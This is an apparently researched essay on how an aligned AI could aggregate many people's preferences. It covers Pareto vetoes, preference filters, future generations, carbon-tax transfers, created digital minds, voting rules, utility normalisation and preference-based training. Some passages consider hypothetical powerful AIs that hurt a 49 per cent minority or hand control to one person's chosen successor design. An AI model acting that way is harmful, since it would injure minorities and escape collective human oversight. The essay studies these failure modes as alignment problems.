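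Bob objects to an unethical ruler and needn't want Dave to feel anything in particular, so Randall's filter doesn't remove his veto, as Cederborg points out. Cederborg wants Dave to have a say over any demand that refers to him, including Bob's if it is interpreted as a demand about Dave. But this doesn't help with the two admirers of ancient Egypt who want to use the same stones for different temples, since neither demand refers to a person.

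Dworkin's filter removes Bob's objection because it is political. It would also remove the objection of a democrat who thinks no one should rule without being elected, however kind the ruler. Both care who holds power and how that ruler behaves, and both might refuse any amount of wealth as compensation. A filter that excludes Bob's objection but counts the democrat's has to distinguish between their moral views, not just between kinds of preference.

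*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's commitment to equality can be part of what that person values. It distinguishes welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from what the person prefers all things considered.

Suppose a mother has 10 units and her daughter has 2, and the mother wants an AI to transfer 3 of her units to the daughter. If only people's preferences about their own welfare count, the transfer isn't a Pareto improvement, because the mother falls from 10 to 7. This filter is meant to stop people from blocking one another's gains, but it would also rule out her gift. It would rule out Ord's trade between Victoria and Paul too, because she would lose some income, he would lose meat, and neither would get anything for themselves. Filters can therefore remove options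 from the admissible set as well as add them.

Chang raises a related objection to Dworkin, who would also ignore people's choices about their own lives if those choices depended on their moral views. A planner who followed this rule would try to make environmentalists recycle less, because the planner would count the time they spend on it but not the satisfaction they get from it. Chang would let moral views count where they shape people's own lives, so Gregg's religion may determine what Gregg eats but not what happens to Steve.

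A rule could also count preferences about others when they lead someone to accept a loss, but ignore them when they lead someone to oppose another person's gain. This would allow the mother's gift and Ord's trade while overriding Gregg. But applying the rule repeatedly to the book brings back Sen's circle. Lewd may take the unread book, since Prude's objection is nosy. Both men then agree to give it to Prude. Prude may then put it down, since Lewd's objection is nosy, and the book is unread again. Applying the rule only once stops the circle but leaves Lewd with the book, although both men would prefer Prude to have it.

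Concern for strangers matters more when they have no veto to protect themselves with. Suppose a plan makes farm animals suffer more in return for slightly cheaper meat. If only humans' preferences about their own lives count, nobody can object on the animals' behalf. Randall's filter and Cederborg's two-part rule would both allow citizens to object, the latter because it applies only to preferences about people. The designers could instead count the animals themselves, but that would be a decision about who has a say, not about which human preferences matter.

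### Whether a filter can be neutral

Dworkin argued that ignoring external preferences treats people more equally than counting them. Suppose Ana has ten friends, each of whom gains a tenth of a point whenever she gains a point. A point for Ana then adds two points to the group's total, while a point for Cal, who has no friends, adds one. Dworkin called this "double counting", because a person's success depends partly on how much others like them.

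The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out the friends' preferences undercounts the friends. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, since counting external preferences is double counting only if they should have had no weight to begin with. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument rather than to make it.

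Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because of who they are. Utilitarianism gives equal weight to everyone's preferences, so a utilitarian must regard the Nazi's political theory as false and can't treat it as one more taste to satisfy. Chang thinks this proves less than Dworkin claims, because a utilitarian can consistently believe that a theory is false and still count its supporters' wishes. Dworkin's argument would also exclude people who support John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, which isn't utilitarian either.

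The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting every preference. He argued that a persecutor's desires would outweigh his victims' suffering only in far-fetched cases, and that such cases are a poor test of a moral theory. Chang answers that the desires don't have to be strong if there are enough persecutors. Suppose persecution takes 1,000 points from each victim and gives each persecutor 1 point. Persecution then increases the total once there are more than 1,000 persecutors for each victim. Reducing the persecutors' pleasure to a hundredth of a point only raises that threshold to 100,000, so Chang would ignore the pleasure entirely.

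A Pareto rule lets each victim refuse, so it has no such threshold, but it can treat very different losses alike. Sen compared a tax that helps a poor man at a rich man's expense with a policy that lets the poor man torture the rich one. Suppose that under either policy the poor man's score rises from 4 to 8 and the rich man's falls from 10 to 8. Any method based only on these scores must rank the two policies equally. A Pareto rule forbids both, because the rich man loses two points either way. To treat the torture as worse than the tax, people have to consider what caused the gains and losses.

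Chang accepts that this means giving up neutrality. In Chang's theory, the source of a person's satisfaction matters as well as the amount, so the theory is no longer utilitarian in the usual sense. It rests on the moral principle that everyone is owed equal concern and respect. Harsanyi's appeal to general goodwill is also a moral principle, although he presented it as part of utilitarianism. Neither principle would persuade Gregg, who thinks his god has decided how much concern heretics deserve.

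Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that preferences can settle what an AI should do, and want the people affected to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. For example, most users might enjoy a program that writes stories using copyrighted work, but copyright holders could still have a veto. The reason could be respect for their claim to what they made, or a policy that everyone would accept after thinking it through. By the same reasoning, Steve's claim over his own body would let him veto his punishment, while Gregg couldn't veto Steve's cure because he has no claim over Steve's body. But people would have to agree on these claims first, and Gregg would take part in the negotiations.

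Filtering can therefore make the set non-empty, as its supporters want, by admitting a plan that was blocked only by a preference the filter ignores. But the plan isn't a Pareto improvement on people's full preferences, since Gregg is still worse off in his own view. In the book example, the filtered preferences can even favor a change that everyone dislikes. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell claim that any measure of social welfare that depends on more than people's utilities will sometimes favor such a change. Chang responds by putting unanimous preferences first and using principles of fairness only when people disagree. This protects Prude and Lewd from a change they both oppose but doesn't restore Gregg's veto.

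Overriding Gregg may be right, but it weakens one of the practical arguments for a Pareto rule, which is that people who can't lose have less reason to fight. Gregg thinks he is losing, and leaving his preference out of the calculation doesn't make him less willing to resist. The police can deal with him if he is one man, but if he leads a country with its own AI project, its rivals may have to either offer him something for his consent or defend themselves against him.

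## Future people and minds not yet created

Unlike Gregg and Steve, most of the people who will live with a long-run decision haven't been born, so they can't object to a plan, accept an offer or lie about what they want. The decision also affects who will be born, so it is hard to say what leaving them no worse off would mean.

### People who would not otherwise exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this problem in 1984. In one of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a community can conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for everyone living in the next two centuries, but much worse for those who come later.

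A community's choice to deplete or conserve its resources affects who is born later, because it changes people's jobs, their partners and when they have children. Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, points out that each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so even small changes in how people live lead to different children. After two centuries, hardly anyone in the depleted world would have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that depletion made them worse off, even though it seems obvious that it harms them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

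Suppose Ana is alive today and one more person will be born later. Who that is depends on what the community does.

| Plan | Ana | The person born later |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve (the baseline) | 10 | Dora, 12 |
| Use up | 11 | Eli, 4 |
| Invest | 11 | Fay, 20 |

Eli has a poor life, but everyone in the example would rather exist than not. Broome shows that a Pareto comparison can then mean several things. If the people who live under a plan judge it, using up and investing both pass against conserving, because Eli and Fay would otherwise never exist. If the people who live in the baseline judge it, both fail, because Dora would never exist. If only people who exist either way count, both pass, because Ana gains. Under each test, using up and investing either both pass or both fail, although Eli ends up with 4 and Fay with 20.

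Counting only people who exist either way can also produce a circular ranking. In another of Broome's examples, each of three possible worlds contains two people, one with a good life and one with a worse life.

| World | Kim | Lee | Mo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worse | good | not born |
| 2 | not born | worse | good |
| 3 | good | not born | worse |

Suppose there are three possible worlds, and any two of them have only one person in common. Lee is in worlds 1 and 2 and is better off in 1. Kim is in worlds 1 and 3 and is better off in 3. Mo is in worlds 2 and 3 and is better off in 2. An AI that kept making Pareto improvements, treating each new world as the next baseline, would go from 2 to 1 to 3 and back to 2. A fixed baseline would prevent this cycle, but the choice of baseline would then determine which world the AI ends up with.

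### Who can object on their behalf

A rule could count only people who are alive now or who will exist whatever anyone decides. The community could then use up its resources, since Ana gains and nobody else counts. Living people who care about their descendants could still object, and under a strict Pareto rule one objection would block the plan. But that objection is a preference about others, so Dworkin's filter would exclude it. Counting such objections also lets living people control how later people live. For example, a believer could veto every future in which his religion dies out.

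Another approach compares generations instead of individuals. Broome discusses a test by the philosopher Patrick Suppes that pairs each person in one world with someone in the other. A change passes if at least one person is better off than their partner and nobody is worse off. Using up fails because Eli, with 4, is worse off than any possible partner. Investing passes because Ana has 11 instead of 10 and Fay has 20 where Dora had 12.

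Pairing people by welfare rank gives the answer most people would want, but it requires comparing one person's welfare with another's, which the Pareto test was meant to avoid. It also gives up the guarantee that no individual is made worse off. If Ana has 10 and Ben has 4, a change that gives Ana 5 and Ben 10 passes, because the worse-off person now has 5 instead of 4 and the better-off person still has 10, yet Ana loses half of what she had. Pairing fails when the two worlds contain different numbers of people. A good policy can also fail the test if it happens to lead to the birth of one person who would be miserable however rich he was.

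Broome therefore prefers a different test for each group. Every present person must find the change no worse than the baseline, while future people must inherit resources at least as beneficial as those the baseline would leave. This lets people compare inheritances without knowing who will receive them, but it doesn't limit how many people share them. Suppose the baseline leaves 1,000 units to 100 people, or 10 each. A policy that leaves 1,100 units of the same goods to 200 people passes, although each person gets only 5.5. Broome accepts that his test can permit a change that leaves every future person worse off.

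A trustee could speak for people who don't exist yet. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their work but can't block their decisions. Under a Pareto rule, a trustee would have a veto. The trustee would have to represent whoever lives in, say, 2200, because a trustee for Dora would veto anything that prevented her birth, including Fay's much better life. The trustee would also have to guess what those people will want, like Broome's forester, who has to choose between planting oaks and redwoods that nobody will cut down for centuries.

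Adding a trustee with a veto can never make another plan admissible, because any plan that eleven trustees all accept would also pass with only ten of them. If each trustee independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a plan, all ten will accept it only 35 per cent of the time. Giving every generation its own trustee therefore makes deadlock more likely. A single trustee for all generations avoids this, but would have to weigh the interests of people living in 2200 against those of people living in 2900.

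The number of trustees also affects how much each party gets. Suppose present people and a single trustee divide 100 units under Nash's solution, from a baseline of zero, and each side values every unit equally. Each side gets 50. If each of the next nine centuries has its own trustee, present people get 10. A group that wanted more for its own descendants would therefore have a reason to ask for a separate trustee.

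### Cutting emissions without a sacrifice

Climate policy is a useful test of these ideas, because economists have calculated what it would take to leave no generation worse off. People who burn fossil fuels now benefit, while much of the harm falls on people born later. Broome argues that the present generation can prevent this harm without making a sacrifice, although many assume otherwise. He calls this approach "efficiency without sacrifice".

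In *A World Climate Bank*, Broome and Foley (2016) give the example of two islands. Factories on Windward Island cover Leeward Island in smog. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is so strong that they can't send anything back, just as people in 2200 can't send anything to people today. But the Windward Islanders also float gifts downwind, so they can reduce the smog and compensate themselves by keeping some of the gifts.

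The present generation leaves roads, cities and other capital to its successors. Suppose it plans to leave capital worth 100 units, along with pollution that does 30 units of damage, so that future people inherit a net 70. Preventing the pollution would cost 10. If the present generation spends 12 less on capital, it can pay for the prevention and keep 2 for itself. Future people then inherit 88 with no damage, a gain of 18.

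A generation that would leave nothing to its successors anyway cannot compensate itself by leaving them less, but it could still be repaid through pensions. Today's young workers would pay more to today's old people, then get the money back in old age from later workers, who benefit from the cleaner air.

Even if the present generation as a whole loses nothing, some people in it will lose something. Drivers will pay more for fuel, and coal mine owners will have to leave coal in the ground. Broome and Foley would compensate drivers and other consumers partly by cutting other taxes. They would pay the owners only what their reserves are really worth. This is less than the market price, because burning all known reserves would ruin the economy that is supposed to buy them. The rest of the money would come from a World Climate Bank, which would sell bonds lasting perhaps 300 years. Investors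 would buy these bonds instead of paying for new roads and factories, so future people would inherit less capital.

### A carbon tax with payments between generations

*Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021) calculates how large the gain could be. Its 55-period model includes overlapping generations, clean energy, and coal, oil and gas that become more expensive to extract. The model uses the economist William Nordhaus's equations for how carbon affects temperature and how temperature affects output, and assumes high-end damage.

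A carbon tax by itself would make some people worse off, because today's workers would pay for emissions cuts while later households enjoyed a cooler planet (*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, 2026). Kotlikoff and colleagues therefore looked for the combination of a carbon tax and payments between generations that would raise every generation's welfare by the same percentage, and by as much as possible. The best tax starts at $70 and rises by 1.5 per cent a year, reaching about $147 after 50 years. Every generation's welfare rises by almost 5 per cent, but only with large transfers.

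*Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (2021), a follow-up by most of the same economists, divides the world into 18 regions. In the 2023 revision, which again assumes severe damage, the tax starts at $87.50 and rises by 1.4 per cent a year, limiting warming by 2100 to about 2.1°C instead of 3.1°C. Dividing the gains equally makes everyone better off by the equivalent of 4.3 per cent more consumption, but requires very unequal payments. People in Russia, Eastern Europe and former Soviet Central Asia who are already alive or soon to be born receive payments worth about 15 per cent of their consumption, because their industries depend heavily on fossil fuels. Indians born after 2200 pay about 40 per cent of their consumption.

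| How the gains are divided | Gain for most people | Highest payment by any generation in India |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among everyone | 4.3% | 39.9% of lifetime consumption |
| Only among future generations | 7.7% for future people, none for living people | 38.2% |
| Equally, but nobody pays more than 10% | 4.0% | 10% |

All three policies are Pareto improvements in the model. Under the equal division, the Indians who pay 40 per cent are still 4.3 per cent better off than they would be with unchecked warming, because it would hurt them so badly. With the 10 per cent limit, India's biggest winners gain 35.6 per cent. Most other people give up only 0.3 percentage points for this, so the rule for choosing among Pareto improvements matters far more to these Indians than to anyone else.

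The model doesn't account for the non-identity problem. It compares people born in the same region and year with and without the tax as if they were the same people, so a gain for Indians born in 2285 is a gain for whoever is born then. The model also leaves out climate shocks and assumes that each generation cares only about itself. It assumes that later generations will pay what earlier ones decided they owed, although people who already have a cooler planet could stop paying. The gain falls by about 60 per cent if China doesn't take part, and by 35 per cent if everyone waits 20 years.

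A more recent model yields smaller gains. In *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025), the tax follows a simple rule based on cumulative emissions, and transfers leave the first generations about as well off as they would have been otherwise. Later generations gain up to nearly 1.4 per cent, and overall social welfare rises by 0.42 per cent. Average damage falls only slightly, but the policy prevents the worst outcomes. The two models divide the gains differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gain from a Pareto improvement could evidently be much less than 5 per cent.

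### Paying polluters to stop

Broome and Foley don't claim that people who pollute deserve to be paid for stopping. If a man unjustly harms a woman every day and she pays him to stop, both are better off, but he has still wronged her. Future Indians in the model are in the woman's position. They pay the most because they would suffer the most, and some of the largest payments go to regions that burn a lot of fossil fuel.

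The models, like Buchanan and Tullock's scheme for factory smoke, start from a baseline that includes the pollution. This fits badly with the idea that nobody may impose a loss on others without their consent, because that idea would forbid the pollution. If the baseline were clean air, the polluters would owe the compensation.

Broome and Foley accept that the best response to climate change would probably require a sacrifice. They mention an estimate that present people could give up perhaps 2 per cent of their income and bring about a much larger gain for the world in 150 years. They prefer a Pareto improvement because decades of negotiations have convinced them that governments won't agree to a sacrifice. Their case is therefore practical rather than moral, but governments haven't created a World Climate Bank either in the ten years since Broome and Foley proposed it.

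Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, argues that the approach depends on doubtful assumptions and could harm present and future generations. One danger is that governments sell the bonds, spend the money on their own voters and don't cut emissions enough. Future people would then inherit a dirty atmosphere and less capital, and no one could have objected on their behalf.

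### Minds that somebody chooses to create

Parents can influence how many children they have, but they can't decide what each child will want. A superintelligence might be able to create any number of minds with any preferences its makers chose.

CEV, as Yudkowsky describes it, starts from the humans who are alive when the AI runs. Arbital defends this as a simple boundary that includes everyone who takes part in current politics. The boundary includes small children and people who have never heard of AI, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. That reason applies equally to people who haven't been born. Arbital's main answer to similar questions about animals and the dead is that living people can decide to protect others if, on reflection, they want to.

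Arbital considers a case in which 90 per cent of people would, even after reflection, like to create artificial people and hurt them. The other 10 per cent would be horrified, but they could lose even in a parliament that let them spend all their influence on this one issue, because the majority would enjoy its power so much.

A bargain can have the same result even when very few people are cruel. Suppose Ana would gain 10 points from creating a mind that suffers terribly, and Cal would lose 3 points from knowing about it. If Ana gives Cal something worth 4 points to each of them, she ends up 6 points ahead and he ends up 1 point ahead. If nobody else objects, this is a Pareto improvement among existing people, even if the new mind's life scores −1,000. Only someone who cared about the mind and refused every payment could stop it. The same kind of refusal let Bob block everything in the earlier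 example. A rule that overrode everyone who refused every payment would prevent that, but it would also leave created minds without protection.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests letting the people who contributed to the AI project approve or reject what humanity as a whole wants. The AI would extrapolate their preferences separately. If the contributors rejected the result, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's interests if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This could save the artificial people, but only if the contributors were kinder than everyone else, and it gives a small group a veto.

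A commenter on Arbital doubts that giving equal weight to every living human is an obvious boundary. A rich woman could argue for weighting people by their current influence, and a woman with many children could argue for including future generations. The commenter suggests giving each person enough influence that nobody has a reason to oppose the project. That might prevent conflict among people who can fight, but it would give nothing to minds that don't exist yet, because they can't threaten anyone.

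### Giving created minds a vote

Letting created minds take part rewards whoever creates the most. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds with stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such minds might turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans, and could soon outnumber them because they can be made so quickly.

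In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million AI duplicates just in time for them to register for an election. Making them wait eighteen years to vote seems excessive if they already have adult minds. But if they wait seven years, as immigrants typically do before they can apply for citizenship, they could still cause political chaos a few elections later.

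How much someone gains by creating copies who share their preferences depends on the decision rule. In a lottery among 8 billion people, someone who made 8 billion such copies would get their way about half the time. Suppose Ana and Ben would each get 50 of 100 units under Nash's bargaining solution. If Ana first makes eight copies who want exactly what she wants, her side gets 90 and Ben gets 10. Making the copies enjoy each unit a thousand times as much wouldn't increase her side's share, because Nash's solution ignores the scale of each person's utility.

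If created minds have vetoes, a single new mind with Bob's preferences could block every plan that left Dave unpunished. Cederborg's argument about vetoes depended on whether anyone would keep such an extreme view after reflection. Somebody could build a mind that would keep it, and a government that preferred the baseline would have a reason to do so.

A veto might not protect the created minds either. Suppose an AI company designs servants who love serving and would refuse their freedom. They approve of everything that happens to them, so the plan passes. They also raise the non-identity problem. They can't say that another design would have made them freer, because the company would then have made different minds.

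One remedy is to count only minds that existed before anyone expected the rule to apply. Copies made later would have no votes or vetoes, so making them would bring no political advantage. But if the decision were permanent, later minds would never have a say in it, even those who had to live under it.

Designers could deny later minds a vote and still protect them, for example by scoring never existing as zero and forbidding the creation of any life that scores below zero. The mind that Ana wanted to hurt would then count as worse off than in the baseline, so her bargain with Cal would fail. The rule would still allow the loyal servants and a vast number of lives barely worth living. Someone would also have to judge how good each life is, and that shouldn't be a designer who benefits from the mind's work.

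### Animals

Animals alive today already have interests, so ignoring them needs a different defence. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving them out of CEV. Humans might be mistaken about how much animals matter, and including animals from the start would make that mistake hard to correct. Extrapolating an animal's preferences might also produce something very strange, such as a wish to rule over other suffering animals. And animals can't sponsor an AI project or withdraw their support from it. This last reason may explain why a project could get away with excluding them, but it doesn't make the exclusion fair.

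If animals had vetoes, few changes to nature would pass. A plan that saved rabbits from foxes would leave the foxes hungry unless somebody fed them. The non-identity problem arises again on farms. Chickens raised for meat usually live only a few weeks, so almost all the chickens affected by a long-run decision haven't hatched yet. Closing the worst farms would prevent billions of miserable lives without making any of those future chickens better off, since they would never exist. If one person would miss the cheap meat and nobody compensated him, a Pareto rule that counted only existing creatures could block the closures.

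## Who prevails under other rules, and how bad the outcome can be

Whether a veto like that is worth accepting depends partly on what would happen without it. Imagine a population of 100 people, with a majority of 51 who agree with one another about everything, a minority of 48 who do too, and one extremist. They can stay at the baseline, where everyone scores 0, or adopt one of three plans. Assume for now that a point means the same to everyone.

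| Plan | Each of the 51 | Each of the 48 | The extremist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | +11 | −100 | 0 | −4,239 |
| C | +10 | +10 | −1 | 989 |
| S | −10 | −10 | +1,000 | 10 |

M is slightly better than C for the majority but terrible for the minority. C helps everyone except the extremist, who loses a point. S helps only the extremist.

| Rule | How it chooses | Result | Lowest score here | Protection in other cases |
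|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | The option that beats every other in a two-way vote | M, the majority's favourite | −100 | None for a minority |
| Sum of utilities | The highest total | C, the minority's favourite | −1 | None if other people gain enough |
| Random dictator | One person, drawn by lot, decides | M 51%, C 48%, S 1% | −100 | None, though a rare wish seldom wins |
| Compensation in principle (Kaldor–Hicks) | A change passes if the winners could repay the losers and still gain | C | −1 | None, since nobody has to pay |
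| Proportional veto core | Each group can strike off a share of the options that grows with its size | C | −1 | Only for groups large enough to strike something off |
| Strict Pareto rule | Only Pareto improvements on the baseline | The baseline, nobody's favourite | 0 | Nobody who counts ends up below the baseline |

Under the strict rule, the extremist saves himself one point and deprives the other 99 people of 990 in total. If points could be transferred like money, the 99 could give him two points between them, about 0.02 each, and C would become a Pareto improvement. The deadlock lasts only if he refuses such a transfer or nobody can make one.

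### Majorities that barely care

M beats C by 52 votes to 48, because the extremist prefers 0 to −1 and sides with the majority. It also beats S by 51 to 49 and the baseline by 51 to 48, with the extremist indifferent. M wins all its two-way votes, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Under M instead of C, each member of the majority gains one point and each member of the minority loses 110. The votes would be the same if M gave the minority −1,000,000.

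In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers a 51 per cent majority who would find it mildly pleasant if a powerful AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. An AI that always chose the Condorcet winner would hurt the minority in this way. Letting people vote on lotteries over outcomes doesn't help, since the majority would vote for a lottery that made this outcome certain.

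In ordinary politics, a majority that persecuted nearly half the population could start a civil war, and people who barely care won't take that risk. Cederborg argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could remove the risk.

His conclusion follows from the definition of a Condorcet winner, but it requires a majority that can't be split. In the example, the minority needs to win over only three of the 51 to defeat M. If people can transfer points, the minority could offer those three two points each, and each minority member would give up only an eighth of a point. Real majorities are usually not united enough to prevent such deals. Cederborg thinks solid majorities might matter more among extrapolated preferences, especially if many people turn out to value agreeing with the majority for its own sake.

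When majorities shift from one question to the next, there may be no Condorcet winner, because one majority can prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the chance that such a cycle exists somewhere in people's preferences approaches certainty as their number grows. A cycle among options that nobody would choose does no harm, but if the leading options form a cycle, another rule is needed to choose between them.

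If a dictator is drawn by lot, the majority is no longer certain to win. The minority still does badly, with an expected score of 0.51 × (−100) + 0.48 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = −46.3. The main attraction of the draw is that voters have no reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if its voter is drawn, and then it decides everything. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the draw as its main example of a rule that people can't manipulate by lying.

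A single draw among 8 billion people would almost never pick a lone extremist. With 100 people and a new draw every year, he would have a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once in a century. If people negotiate knowing that a draw will decide the outcome should they fail to agree, as the delegates in PCEV do, even a small chance of winning gives him bargaining power.

### Adding up scores

Adding up utilities counts how much the minority would suffer under M, so M is easily rejected. But the extremist can decide the outcome if his preference is strong enough. If his score for S is 2,000 instead of 1,000, the total for S rises to 1,010 and S beats C.

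A defender of summing could accept this result if the extremist really gained that much, but observing him isn't enough to establish that he did. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia explain why in *Policy Aggregation*. Doubling all of a person's scores leaves every choice he would make unchanged. The extremist would therefore behave the same way whether his scores for C and S were −1 and 1,000 or −2 and 2,000, but the sum selects C in the first case and S in the second.

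The Kaldor–Hicks test has the same weakness if points can be transferred like money. Both C and S pass when compared with the baseline. S passes because the extremist could compensate the other 99 people for the 990 points they lose and keep 10. The test favours C over S because moving from S to C gains the 99 people 1,980 points and loses the extremist 1,001. If S gave the extremist 2,000 points instead of 1,000, he would lose 2,001 in that move, and the test would favour S, which could leave everyone else at −10.

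One way to stop large numbers from dominating is to rescale everyone's utilities before adding them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines several ways to do this and tentatively favors giving everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. It argues that someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence on the total, and that the further a person's utilities are from being all equal, the more influence that person has. With the usual measure of distance, giving everyone equal influence means giving everyone the same variance.

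This rescaling works well in the example. If the four options count equally, the rescaled totals are about 71 for C, −44 for M and −68 for S. The extremist can raise his score for S to a million without changing the result, because the rescaling shrinks his scores to match.

Cederborg found that the method breaks down when the list of options is very long. He imagines a man who values exactly one option and thinks all the others equally bad. Nearly all his scores are the same, so they have very little variance and the rescaling stretches them greatly. With *N* equally weighted options, the gap between his favourite and the rest becomes *N*/√(*N* − 1), or roughly √*N*. For an ordinary person who likes half the options and dislikes the rest, the gap is only 2. Suppose that all his opponents split the options this way, dislike his favourite, and agree on something better.

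| Number of options | His gap after rescaling | Opponents he can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10²¹ | about 32 billion | about 16 billion |

A powerful AI would have an immense number of options, including every possible design for a successor. Cederborg's man wants the AI to build a successor with one exact design as soon as possible and hand it control. Most people would be nearly as happy with many slightly different designs, so he outvotes all of them, even if his design is the worst possible outcome for everyone else. Cederborg admits it is hard to predict what such an unusual person would ask for.

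The table counts every option equally, but the normalisation paper proposes weighting options by the probability a decision-maker would assign to facing them before learning anything about the world. The man would then outvote 8 billion opponents only if his favourite had a weight below about one in 2.6 × 10²⁰. A weight that low is still possible for one exact design among all those an AI could build. Whoever set the weights could decide how much power the man had.

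Scoring everyone's best option 1 and worst option 0 would limit the man's influence, since no one could then contribute more than one point. It also selects C in the example. The normalisation paper rejects this method because it favours people who see things in black and white. Suppose Ana thinks every lie is as bad as anything could be, while Ben's scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. When they disagree about telling a lie to save a family, the choice spans Ana's whole scale but only a tiny part of Ben's, so she can outvote a huge number of people like him.

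People could also pretend to be like Ana, or like the man who wants only one thing. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that under any rescaling that leads to Pareto optimal results, people can sometimes gain by lying about what they want, unless the rescaling makes one person a dictator.

### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule in 1981 that gives vetoes to groups instead of individuals. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, give the formula. If there are *n* people and *m* options, a group of *k* people can strike off

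⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 people and four options, counting the baseline as one, 25 people can't strike off anything. A group of 26 can strike off one option, 51 can strike off two, and 76 can strike off three.

A group blocks an option if all its members prefer certain other options to it and the group has enough vetoes to strike off everything except those options. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. In the example, the 48 block M and the 51 block S. All 99 prefer C to the baseline and have three vetoes, enough to strike off everything except C, so they block the baseline. The 52 people who prefer M to C would need three vetoes to strike off everything except M, but they have only two, so C is in the core.

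Ianovski and Kondratev also suggest a procedure for choosing a single winner, in which everyone eats away at their least favourite remaining option at the same speed. By the time the others have eaten all of S, M and the baseline, the extremist has eaten about 3 per cent of C.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) reports Moulin's proof that if groups can veto a larger share of the options than their share of the population, sometimes no option is left. This helps explain why a one-person veto causes so much trouble, since under the strict Pareto rule one person in 100 can veto every option except the baseline.

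The drawback is that small groups lose their protection. If M harmed 25 people instead of 48, and the majority had 23 more members, nobody could block M. A single victim among 100 people cannot block any option unless there are at least 101, and with 101 can block only one.

The result also depends on who writes the list, because the majority can win by adding plans that no one would choose. Suppose it adds two more versions of M, each slightly worse for both groups but still better than C for the majority. There are now six options, and the majority can strike off three, including C, which leaves the three versions of M. The minority can strike off only two, so it removes the worse versions and is left with the original M at −100.

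Dong and colleagues use a modified rule in which people can't help block an option they find acceptable. If everyone accepts any option that is at least as good for them as the baseline, the majority can no longer block C. But with the two extra versions on the list, the minority still can't block the original M, so the rule permits both C and M, and choosing between them requires a later decision. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people accept that option.

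Whether to protect minorities in this way depends on what the group is deciding. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine 60 people who rank a above b above c, and 40 who rank b above c above a. If the options are candidates for president, a might make sense, since 60 per cent of the public would oppose b's plans. But if they are meeting times, a would leave the hall half empty, and if they are ways to settle an armed conflict, a is unlikely to end the fighting. A permanent agreement between rival governments with advanced AI looks more like the armed conflict than the election.

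People have already applied the veto core to practical disputes. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) mentions where to put wind farms and how to manage spent nuclear fuel, and proposes a family of rules that lets designers choose how far to favour minorities over majorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a statement should count as common ground only if it is in the core, because the core lets even a minority avoid the statements it most dislikes. None of these uses involves an irreversible decision about everyone's future.

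### Training AI on many people's judgements

Companies often train chat models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a scoring model to their choices. Researchers who study how this training combines conflicting judgements often mention Pareto, but they usually mean the weak requirement, Pareto optimality. Alamdari and colleagues, for example, require Pareto optimality of every method they consider.

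This demand does not protect the 48. All four options in the example are Pareto optimal, because any move from one to another makes somebody worse off, so a system that fully satisfied the demand could still choose M. Micha (2025) shows in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a common training method can violate even this demand. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* gives a case where one answer is less helpful and more toxic than another but gets a higher score. More flexible scoring models can still produce this error, but in theory, collecting judgements evenly across the range of possible answers prevents it.

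Whether C or M wins can depend on a seemingly technical choice about how to process people's replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the standard method ranks options by the Borda count. With four options, each person gives three points to their favourite, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last. The 100 people would give C 246 points and M 154.5, if the options the extremist ranks equally split their points. But many developers first replace the individual replies to each comparison with the majority's choice. The method then ranks options by how many two-way votes they win, and M comes first.

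Borda counting is also vulnerable to near-copies. Adding the two extra versions of M that defeat the veto core would put M ahead of C by 353.5 points to 342. Halpern and colleagues treat this as a practical danger because language models produce many answers that differ only in wording.

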